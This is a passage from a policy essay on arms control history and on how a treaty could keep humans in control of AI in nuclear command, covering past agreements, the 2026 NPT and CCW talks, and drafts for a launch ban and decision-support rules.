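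China and France did not join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. A treaty on AI in nuclear command would fail to achieve much of its purpose if the United States and Russia wrote it first and China accepted it 24 years later. States without nuclear weapons could join afterwards, as they did in 1963, but China would have to help draft the text. The United States would have to persuade China to take part, whereas in 1971 it kept an agreement closed partly to avoid isolating China.

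## Why did other agreements fail, lapse or get broken?

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026. The ABM and INF treaties had already ended after the United States withdrew from them. Anyone who proposes another agreement among these rivals has to explain why it would fare better. But past agreements failed for different reasons, some of which would not affect a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

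### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his plan to a UN commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country and inspect the rest, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then arrange controls.

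Baruch's American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States was still armed. Gromyko's counterproposal would have had the United States disarm with only a promise that nobody else was building a bomb. The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and it tested a bomb in 1949. The two sides failed to agree even though many people, including many in the elite, saw nuclear technology as an existential risk, according to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

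Rivals can sometimes reduce the risk of conceding first by dividing the exchange into steps. If each side has to give up 10 units of security, the side that goes first risks all 10, but it risks only 1 at a time if they alternate in ten equal steps. In 1946 the main concessions were hard to divide, because the United States could not give up its knowledge of how to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union could not take back what inspectors had seen.

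A ban on machine launch avoids the problem of who gives up a system first, since no state is known to have one. A wider agreement that also restricted launch on warning would face that problem. If Russia stopped relying on launch on warning before the United States did, Russian silos would be more exposed in the meantime, and American planners would have the same worry about going first.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

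The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992, as Finke notes in his survey of earlier treaties. No state has ever withdrawn from the convention, and the Soviet Union had no need to because it could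 break the rules and remain a member.

This failure is the most worrying precedent for a rule on human control, because that rule would also be binding and largely unverified. The more a state could gain by cheating, the more worrying the precedent is.

Secrecy made the Soviet weapons more useful, because an enemy that does not know which germ to expect cannot prepare a vaccine, and a government can deny having caused an epidemic. By contrast, a secret launch machine deters nobody. Its main remaining use is to retaliate after the leaders are dead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an attack that kills them is 1 in 1,000, and that human backups, such as submarine crews or officers in a bunker, would fail to retaliate one time in ten. The machine would then be needed once in 10,000 years on average. If it fired by mistake more often than that, its mistaken launches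 would outnumber the attacks that only it could answer. The machine might also launch some missiles before they were destroyed, but a state can get much of that benefit legally by making its crews faster.

An accident would also do far more harm to a country that cheated on an AI agreement. The leak at Sverdlovsk was a local disaster, but a mistaken nuclear launch would probably bring retaliation against the country that made it.

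Still, the Soviet case gives reason to distrust such calculations. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers saw little military use for them alongside nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union, with its thousands of warheads, had little to gain from cheating, but it cheated on an enormous scale. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. If outsiders in the detection example put the gain from cheating at 1 and Soviet generals put it at 4, with a penalty of 4 in both cases, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

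The convention also permits research for protective purposes, which gave the Soviet programme a cover story. Permitted decision-support software could give an illegal launch programme similar cover.

### Forty-four ratifications

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has been open for signature since 1996 but is still not in force. Article XIV requires all 44 named states with nuclear reactors to ratify it before it can take effect. The negotiators wanted to ensure that it bound every state that might matter, including India, which had opposed the text.

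The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 specific states to enter into force, and it lacks nine of them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, when relations with Russia were still fairly good.

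Requiring all 44 states to ratify makes success unlikely even when most governments are willing. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would is only about 10 per cent (0.95⁴⁴). With a 90 per cent chance for each state, the figure would be 39 per cent if all nine nuclear-armed states had to ratify, and 73 per cent if only three states did. A treaty on human control could easily fail in this way, but its drafters could prevent that by choosing a different rule.

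The test ban has still had some effect. Since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that this restraint is a bad deal for the United States, which has complied with a treaty its Senate rejected while its adversaries, she says, keep active testing programmes. Her objection would be much weaker against a ban on machine launch, because a state that does not automate launch is not left with older or less reliable weapons.

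### Two American withdrawals

In December 2001, George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty hindered defences against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. His administration also considered formal arms control dangerous if it got in the way of weapons the country might need, according to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019).

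Supporters of the treaty had long expected a new arms race if it ended. Dodge points out that the United States and Russia instead agreed to reduce their strategic forces. Moscow had once said that an American exit from the treaty would justify leaving START I, but Russia stayed in it, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records. This is good evidence that the treaty's end did not set off an arms race in the first few years. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including Poseidon, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

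*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as the three reasons for negotiating, and finds that Nixon's government combined them in the ABM Treaty. Thirty years later, Bush wanted the defences that the treaty banned and no longer saw Russia as the main threat. A ban on machine launch would face the same danger if a government came to want an automatic launcher, perhaps because faster missiles had cut its warning time to a few minutes.

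The INF Treaty ended after a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a land-based cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute. In February 2019 Donald Trump gave notice that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August. American officials also complained that China, which was never a party, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

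The dispute lasted five years, even though it was about a missile that the United States could track in flight. An argument about launch software would be harder to settle. China's missiles would matter less to a rule on human control, because staying outside the rule would not give a state a larger arsenal. That state's rivals would still have to worry about its mistakes, though.

### New START

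New START, the last treaty to end, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in all. Its inspections were more thorough than those of most treaties. Each side could inspect the other 18 times a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover as long as their number was clear. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier.

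Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that it was absurd to admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Russia said it would still observe the limits, and it seems mostly to have done so. A US government report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it at times.

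The limits therefore held for nearly six years without inspections, the last three after Russia suspended its participation. That is mildly encouraging for an unverified rule on launch, though both sides could still monitor missiles by satellite.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In Abu Dhabi the two sides reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but only the Russians confirmed this. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, complained that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. He also called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL,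 2026).

No binding agreement has replaced it. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. By July his deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, was saying that Washington had chosen an arms race, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков: США выбрали гонку вооружений* (2026). Putin offered to return to talks on 1 October, but on 20 October Ryabkov said there was still no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings at other events. He thought new consultations among the P5 were possible while France chaired the group. The Shenzhen declaration in November promised a dialogue but set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with what the leaders had decided, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

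When the treaty expired, the two countries also lost a standing commission where their officials had discussed problems with it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, counts this among the main losses from the expiry. Officials now have one fewer place to ask how the other side keeps people in control of launches.

### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards*, his 1992 book on why arms control must fail, the British-American strategist Colin Gray argued that arms agreements merely reflect the state of relations between countries. His evidence was the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks since 1969. He called arms control "either impossible or unimportant" because the hostility that makes enemies need limits on weapons also prevents them from agreeing, and once they are friendly enough to agree, the limits hardly matter.

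Keith Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control* (2020) is a sympathetic account of Gray by a colleague. It cites Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who was on the other side of the debate but conceded that political relations had driven arms control much more than the reverse. Gray also judged Russia accurately, writing in 1999 that its return as a military rival would immediately threaten Ukraine.

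If relations explained everything, agreements would succeed when relations were good and fail when they were bad. The record is more mixed:

| | Agreement reached | Agreement refused or ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor relations** | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Baruch Plan, 1946; INF Treaty, 2019; New START, 2026 |
| **Better relations** | START I, 1991; New START, 2010 | Test ban in the US Senate, 1999; ABM Treaty, 2002 |

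Gray could explain some of the awkward cases. American and Soviet relations were already improving a little in 1971, and Bush could drop the ABM Treaty partly because it no longer seemed important. The Senate's vote is harder for him to explain, because senators rejected the test ban for mattering too much to American security. So is the INF Treaty. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes Ronald Reagan's advisers still arguing, three months before the signing, over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks this doubt probably helped bring about the treaty.

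Gray's argument also cannot be disproved if its defenders can dismiss any agreement that rivals reach as "unimportant". A fair test needs a measure of importance that does not depend on whether states signed. The INF Treaty led to the destruction of about 2,700 missiles, which is important by most standards.

Most of Gray's cases are limits on how many weapons a state may have. Sibylle Bauer, who writes about conventional arms after the Cold War, notes that arms control also includes softer measures such as exchanging information. Rivals can accept a duty to prevent accidents without deciding who should be stronger. Gray's argument is therefore a serious objection to new limits on arsenals or inspections of command software, but a much weaker objection to a short ban on machine launch.

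Vaynman's own theory is more useful here. She has counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including some that victors imposed, and argues that agreements become more likely when political change makes a state less certain about its rival. A state that used to expect cheating may take a chance on a deal, but only with strong monitoring. If it used to expect restraint, it may want to put an informal understanding in writing, and a light exchange of information is then enough. Human control of nuclear weapons seems closer to the second case, because most nuclear-armed states already say that people will stay in charge, and AI is making their rivals less sure of it.

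### What the signed agreements leave out

Looking mainly at agreements that states signed can make hostility seem less of an obstacle than it is. Suppose that rivals have held 100 sets of talks, with these invented results:

| Relations | Talks | Agreements signed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Friendly | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Friendly states were six times as likely to succeed as hostile ones. A historian who studied only the 20 signed agreements might conclude that hostility hardly mattered, because 8 of them, or 40 per cent, were between hostile states. The agreements of 1963 to 2007 therefore prove that rivals can reach a deal, but are weak evidence of how often they do. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by also examining failed talks, in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

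Compliance can mislead in a similar way. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argued that states often keep treaties because they wrote them to require little. If nine of ten parties would have kept people in charge of launches anyway, a treaty could have 90 per cent compliance without changing anybody's behaviour. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, by the political scientist Jana von Stein, examined promises to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict currency payments and found that most of their apparent effect came from which states chose to sign. A reanalysis with another method still found that the promise itself had some effect, so the question is unsettled even for currency payments, where the data are far better than for nuclear weapons.

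But a treaty could help preserve human control even if it only screened out some of the states that planned to cheat. In the earlier example of a promise, state A was 60 per cent confident that B would keep human decision time, and needed to be two-thirds confident to hold back. If half of the governments that secretly planned to automate would refuse to sign a binding text, B's signature would raise A's confidence to 75 per cent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5)). A could then hold back, even though the treaty had not changed B's plans. Some cheats do sign without hesitation, however, as the Soviet Union did with the biological weapons ban, which weakens this argument.

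### Leaving on a few months' notice

Most of these treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The required notice was six months for the ABM and INF treaties and three for New START. It is also three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These are short periods. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which four months' notice would be at the 28th percentile, so most of them require more.

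A US president can also withdraw from a treaty without the legislature's consent. Bush and Trump both withdrew from treaties that the Senate had approved, and neither asked it to vote on withdrawal. A binding agreement would therefore not stop a determined government from withdrawing.

An exit clause forces a government to announce that it is leaving. To leave the ABM Treaty and build missile defences, Bush had to notify Russia, give a reason and wait. The Biden–Xi promise of human control has no such procedure, so either government could abandon it without saying so. Even with exit clauses, the ABM Treaty lasted nearly 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, through several changes of government in Washington and Moscow.

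Notice of withdrawal is more useful for missiles than for software. A state that leaves a missile treaty still needs months or years to build many more missiles, so its rivals have time to respond. But an officer could connect an existing program to the launch system in hours. A government that chose to do this during a crisis would not wait out a three-month notice period, and might suspend its obligations instead, as Russia did in 2023. A legal duty would be more likely to work if it also forbade states to build and test such a connection in peacetime, because a government in a crisis would then have no tested connection ready to use.

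## Must a treaty begin with the great powers?

States without nuclear weapons have enough votes at the UN to open negotiations on AI in nuclear command. In December 2025, 118 governments supported resolution 80/23, slightly more than the 113 that had voted nine years earlier to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. The earlier vote led to a treaty within seven months, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

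The forum that drafts a treaty determines who can stop the text, and it strongly affects who will accept the result.

| Route | Who can block the text | Which nuclear-armed states it could bind | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum | Any member | Most or all of the nine | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons |
| General Assembly mandate, decided by vote | More than a third of the states voting | Only those that choose to join | Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 |
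| Treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the group | Only those that choose to join | Landmine ban, 1997 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review | Any of 191 parties | The P5, and only politically | Final document of 2010 |
| P5 or three-power deal | Each negotiator | Three or five at first, perhaps others later | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, and its 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states, so none of them could complain that outsiders were writing the rules. But a handful of members have blocked talks on a fissile material treaty since the mid-1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Consensus becomes harder as a forum grows. If 128 states decided independently and each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all of them accepted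 it. The chance would be about the same for three great powers that were each 65 per cent likely to accept. In practice small states seldom block a text alone, so the odds depend mainly on the few that do.

The General Assembly can get around a veto. India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, and the Assembly then adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade in 2013, and the Assembly adopted it too. China abstained but joined seven years later. In both cases the great powers had helped to write the text, and the vote only overrode a few objectors. If the treaty were about AI in nuclear command, the objectors would include the states it was meant to govern.

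### Wide membership or demanding duties

In a 1996 article explaining why states so often comply with undemanding treaties, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements tempt states more strongly to cheat and therefore need heavier penalties. Depth also affects membership, because governments that want to change little will either stay out of a deep agreement or insist on weakening it.

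Suppose nine states could accept duties up to these invented levels on a ten-point scale: 8, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| How the text is adopted | Most demanding level possible | States bound | Level × states |
|---|---|---|---|
| By consensus | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| By a two-thirds vote | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| By the three keenest states | 7 | 3 | 21 |

The smallest treaty achieves the most by this count, which treats all states alike. Many supporters of treaties among willing states reason this way. However, if the two states at level 1 are the ones with nuclear weapons, only the consensus text binds them.

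Rules on the launch decision require no change from states without nuclear weapons, so adding another 118 such states to a treaty would not change how anyone controls a missile. A ban on letting machines decide to launch would also require little change from most nuclear-armed states, since they say they already comply, so it could have a wide membership without being weakened much. Limits on AI decision support would require much more of them, and a forum that needs everyone's consent would probably reduce those limits to very little.

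### The autonomous weapons talks

The closest current test of these routes is the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea are parties. The CCW does not cover nuclear weapons, so even a strict new protocol would not restrict nuclear launch decisions. But the talks concern the same question of how much control people must keep, and they involve the same great powers.

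The parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to formulate elements of an instrument, without saying whether it would be binding. At a meeting in March 2026, the number of states in favour of moving on to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70, according to Reaching Critical Will's *E-News, March 2026* (2026). The experts then reached consensus on the elements but left the legal form open, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. In October, 163 states in the First Committee called for the negotiation of an instrument.

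The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva on 16–21 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official cited in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The delegates never formally adopted an agenda and met informally all week, so they could not review how states were complying with the existing protocols.

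After talks through the last night, they agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The conference's Swiss president explained that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Rauf says Russia also insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol remains an option, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

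Most of the participants wanted binding rules, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross. The United States and Russia opposed them. Africanews reports that around 100 countries support regulation and also lists Israel as an opponent. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes China's position as strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of ban.

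States therefore have until 2028 to decide whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will prohibit anything and which weapons it will cover. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" because a treaty is still possible. Campaigners called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, but the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the words "by consensus", because Russia or the United States could have refused the finished text even under a mandate to negotiate.

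The experts' partial success is more informative because it shows they could agree on what a rule might contain as long as nobody had to accept it as law. The promises of human control over nuclear weapons are likewise not legally binding.

Rauf expects the states that most want a treaty to consider negotiating outside the CCW if the next two years produce little. A group of willing states did this with cluster munitions, which they banned in 2008 through talks that began in Oslo.

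### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of May 2026

Six months before the Geneva meeting, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty considered but did not adopt a sentence on human control for their final document, which also requires consensus. The first draft called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported this, and that several wanted to go further by requiring the nuclear-weapon states to keep humans in control of decisions on use. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters of some version of the language.

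The first revision, on 13 May, added a reference to risks from "emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence". The second called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* points out that the third removed the reference to human control and mentioned only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". Language on the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces and on interference with command systems was also gone by the fourth and last revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

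Russia had objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary, and InDepthNews (2026) reports that it was the only state to oppose the AI language in the earlier drafts. Yet in its own paper for the conference, Russia stated that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", a passage that strategicsimplicity, in *Messages from Moscow*, singles out as new. That is much firmer than the missile commander's remark that replacing the human was "currently impractical". Russia evidently accepts the principle but resists including it in a document that others have drafted.

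Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. If only Russia objected, that conclusion is too broad, because the United States, Britain and France had already promised more in 2022. But those three states may have been content to let Russia do the objecting.

The AI language did not cause the conference to fail, since it was already out of the draft when the talks broke down on 22 May. They broke down mainly over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran and Iran refused, according to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president then decided not to put the draft to a decision. Even if a sentence on human control had survived the drafting, it would have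 been lost because of the dispute over Iran.

Agreement on a final document would not have created a legal duty either, since such a document is a political commitment. Writing human control into the treaty itself would require an amendment approved by a majority of all parties, including each of the P5. Even then, the amendment would not bind the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. The next review conference is in 2031. This route is therefore better suited to repeating a principle the P5 have already accepted than to creating an obligation.

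### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoided the veto by obtaining a mandate from the General Assembly and negotiating under rules that allowed voting. They adopted the text by 122 votes to 1. Parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

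It has no specific provisions on AI and hardly needs them, because a party without nuclear weapons has no launch to automate. Going further would also be awkward for its members, because a rule that only a human may order a nuclear strike could suggest that some strikes are acceptable. The sponsors of resolution 80/23 tried to rule out that reading by including references to disarmament.

The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to run until 4 December. Governments and organisations raised the new risks of AI in nuclear command and control, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. They were also working on a five-year action plan. Such a plan could commit members to campaign for human control or to work on defining it, but it could not bind nuclear-armed states.

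No nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the nuclear ban treaty, and the world's arsenals are expected to grow. Yet the nuclear powers do not treat it as irrelevant. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, France said it could not accept even a reference to the ban, although the draft only noted that it existed. This is evidence that France worries about the treaty's influence on diplomacy and law, but it does not show that the treaty affects French nuclear policy.

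The Assembly's votes suggest that a rule on AI would have wider appeal than the ban. In 2025 the annual resolution supporting the ban treaty passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Resolution 80/23 had almost the same support but only a fifth as many opponents. Many governments that reject a nuclear ban, including allies of the United States, were therefore unwilling to vote against human control. Sponsors who want these governments to support a treaty would do well to keep it separate from the ban.

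### What landmines can tell us

The landmine ban is the best-known case of a treaty made without most of the great powers. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to prohibit them. Canada then invited every government that wanted a full ban to return in a year and sign one. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997, asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. That December, 122 states signed. Britain and France joined, but the other seven nuclear-armed states have stayed out.

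Some of those seven still changed their behaviour. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Several states outside the treaty, including India, Pakistan and China, announced export limits, and the legal trade nearly disappeared. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty had created a standard that even non-members felt accountable to.

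It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before anyone signed, and many armies already thought mines had little military value. The standard also weakened when war made mines useful again. Russia has laid them across Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

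The evidence suggests that a treaty can strengthen restraint among states that have not joined it, if they do not much want the weapon. The largest powers have little desire to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but Pakistan or North Korea might.

Campaigners would also find it harder to put pressure on states over launch software than over landmines. Journalists can photograph people injured by mines, and investigators can identify who made the mines. Nobody outside a command bunker can see its software, and a violation might cause no visible harm until a city is destroyed. Pressure could still influence what governments say in public, and might push Pakistan or Israel to make a declaration that each has so far avoided.

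### Would a treaty without them govern anything?

Sceptics of the outside route point out that, under the law of treaties, a treaty creates no duty for a state that has not accepted it. Even if the treaty later contributed to customary law, a state that had objected consistently from the start could claim an exemption, and the nuclear-armed states are already recording their objections. The defence scholar Michael Horowitz, whom Hiebert quotes, warns that talks on military AI could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". A text drafted without officers who run nuclear forces might define human control in a way that no real command system could meet, which would give the nuclear-armed states a good reason to ignore it.

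Hiebert accepts much of this but wants middle powers to continue anyway. He argues that they should develop a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and preserve it until the military powers see its value. The same approach might help with nuclear command, where Russia has complained that nobody has agreed on the terms. Governments without nuclear weapons could draft definitions and test them in public, which would require little of them.

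States without nuclear weapons could also accept duties that would change their conduct. Some host warning radars or satellite ground stations, some have companies that could supply software or components for a launch system, and others have drones or cyber units capable of attacking a rival's command network. A treaty could bind them on all these matters even if no nuclear-armed state joined. But most of the hosts are American allies, and no NATO member has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. These allies would be unlikely to sign a treaty on AI in nuclear command if the United States opposed it.

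The sceptics are right about the central duty, a ban on machine launch. Only a state with nuclear weapons can promise to keep software from launching them, so the ban has to include at least some of the nuclear-armed states from the beginning. The sceptics' argument does not apply to a treaty's other duties, or to work on definitions that the great powers might later use.

### Starting with three or five

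A deal among the United States, Russia and China would cover about 90 per cent of the warheads in the world's military stockpiles, according to SIPRI's estimates for January 2025. Adding Britain and France, the other two members of the P5, would bring the share to about 95 per cent. The Arms Control Association suggests that the P5 begin negotiating a "binding declaration" on human control, together with good practices for reducing the risks of AI. Only these five governments could block the declaration, and all five have now affirmed human involvement in nuclear decisions in some form.

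The five already have a forum, the P5 process, which has been under way since 2007, but the Arms Control Association calls it "underperforming". In 2026 the United States proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability among the same five states. China did not embrace the proposal, partly because it left out the treaty on no first use that China prefers. China has, however, agreed to the three-power dialogue promised at Shenzhen, though that dialogue leaves out Britain and France.

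Warhead counts are also a misleading measure of risk. India and Pakistan have fewer than 4 per cent of the stockpiled warheads, but they have some of the shortest decision times and fought each other in 2025. A treaty written for intercontinental missiles might be of little use to them, and India would object to joining on inferior terms. The founders could consult both countries on the definitions before signing and give every later party equal rights. India would be unlikely to accept a treaty that lets its founders veto amendments, as the 1963 test ban does.

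## What could a workable agreement say?

Whoever drafts a treaty on AI in nuclear command has to decide how much of the path from sensor to launch it should cover. A *launch ban* would only forbid states from letting a machine decide whether to launch. A *decision-support treaty* would include that ban and add rules for the software that informs the decision. A *non-interference treaty* would include all of this and also forbid cyberattacks and AI-enabled attacks on another state's NC3.

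### A launch ban

If every party complied with a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, no AI system could start a nuclear war by itself. A leader could still start one in response to an AI system's false warning of an attack. Parties could check compliance, though imperfectly, through specific declarations, switches that inspectors can examine, and their own intelligence gathering.

States that doubt their leaders would survive a first strike have the most reason to refuse. North Korea already has a law that calls for automatic retaliation. Russia might refuse if Perimeter is more automatic than Hoffman's sources described, and Pakistan might want to keep the option of automatic retaliation because it has so little time to judge an Indian missile.

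Su and colleagues propose a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems that is close to this design. They suggest that it might have to cover every dual-capable platform, meaning any vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a state could not escape the ban by calling a nuclear-capable drone conventional. That would be a major sacrifice, because air forces are developing large uncrewed aircraft for conventional war and would have to give up any that could carry a nuclear bomb. A less restrictive rule would forbid states from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that choose their own targets, although a rival would find it harder to check what a drone was carrying than to see that the drone existed.

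*Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025) recommends a similar mixture for military AI as a whole, with prohibitions on a few high-risk uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, and non-binding technical standards and national laws for the rest. This approach is appealing because it would legally bind states only where they would give up little by accepting limits.

### A decision-support treaty

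The additional duties would be to test warning and planning software, confirm any warning through an independent source, give leaders a minimum time to decide, and report regularly on these measures. They would reduce the risk that a leader acts on a software error. They would not stop an enemy from feeding false data to the sensors, or a well-informed leader from making a terrible choice.

Kimball of the Arms Control Association has made the best-known proposal of this type. He wants command systems to have "firebreaks", automatic stops that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. He would also keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a war. In September 2026 he added independent audits to the proposal and suggested technical talks on how to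 build the firebreaks, but he did not say who would conduct the audits.

Separating warning software from launch authority is the easiest of these terms to defend, since the software can work without a connection to the missiles. The ban on AI in targeting is easier to justify in a crisis than in peacetime, when planners have months to review a program's recommendations.

Statistics limits what agreed tests can prove. If a program makes no mistake in *n* independent trials, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A program that examined 100 harmless heat signals a day would examine 365,000 in ten years, so testers would need about 1.1 million trials without an error to show that it would average fewer than one false alarm in that time. They could take these trials from recorded sensor data, because harmless signals are plentiful. But nobody has recordings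 of a real nuclear attack, so testers can only use simulations to find out whether the program would miss one.

A minimum decision time is even harder to write into a treaty, because the time available depends on the flight time of the attacker's missile. Suppose the treaty required ten minutes between the warning and the order. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes, so a president could comply and still launch before it landed. But a missile from a nearby submarine might land in six minutes, and the president could then comply only by absorbing the attack and retaliating afterwards. A ten-minute rule would therefore ban launch on warning against short-range attacks, and Russia and the United States would both see it that way.

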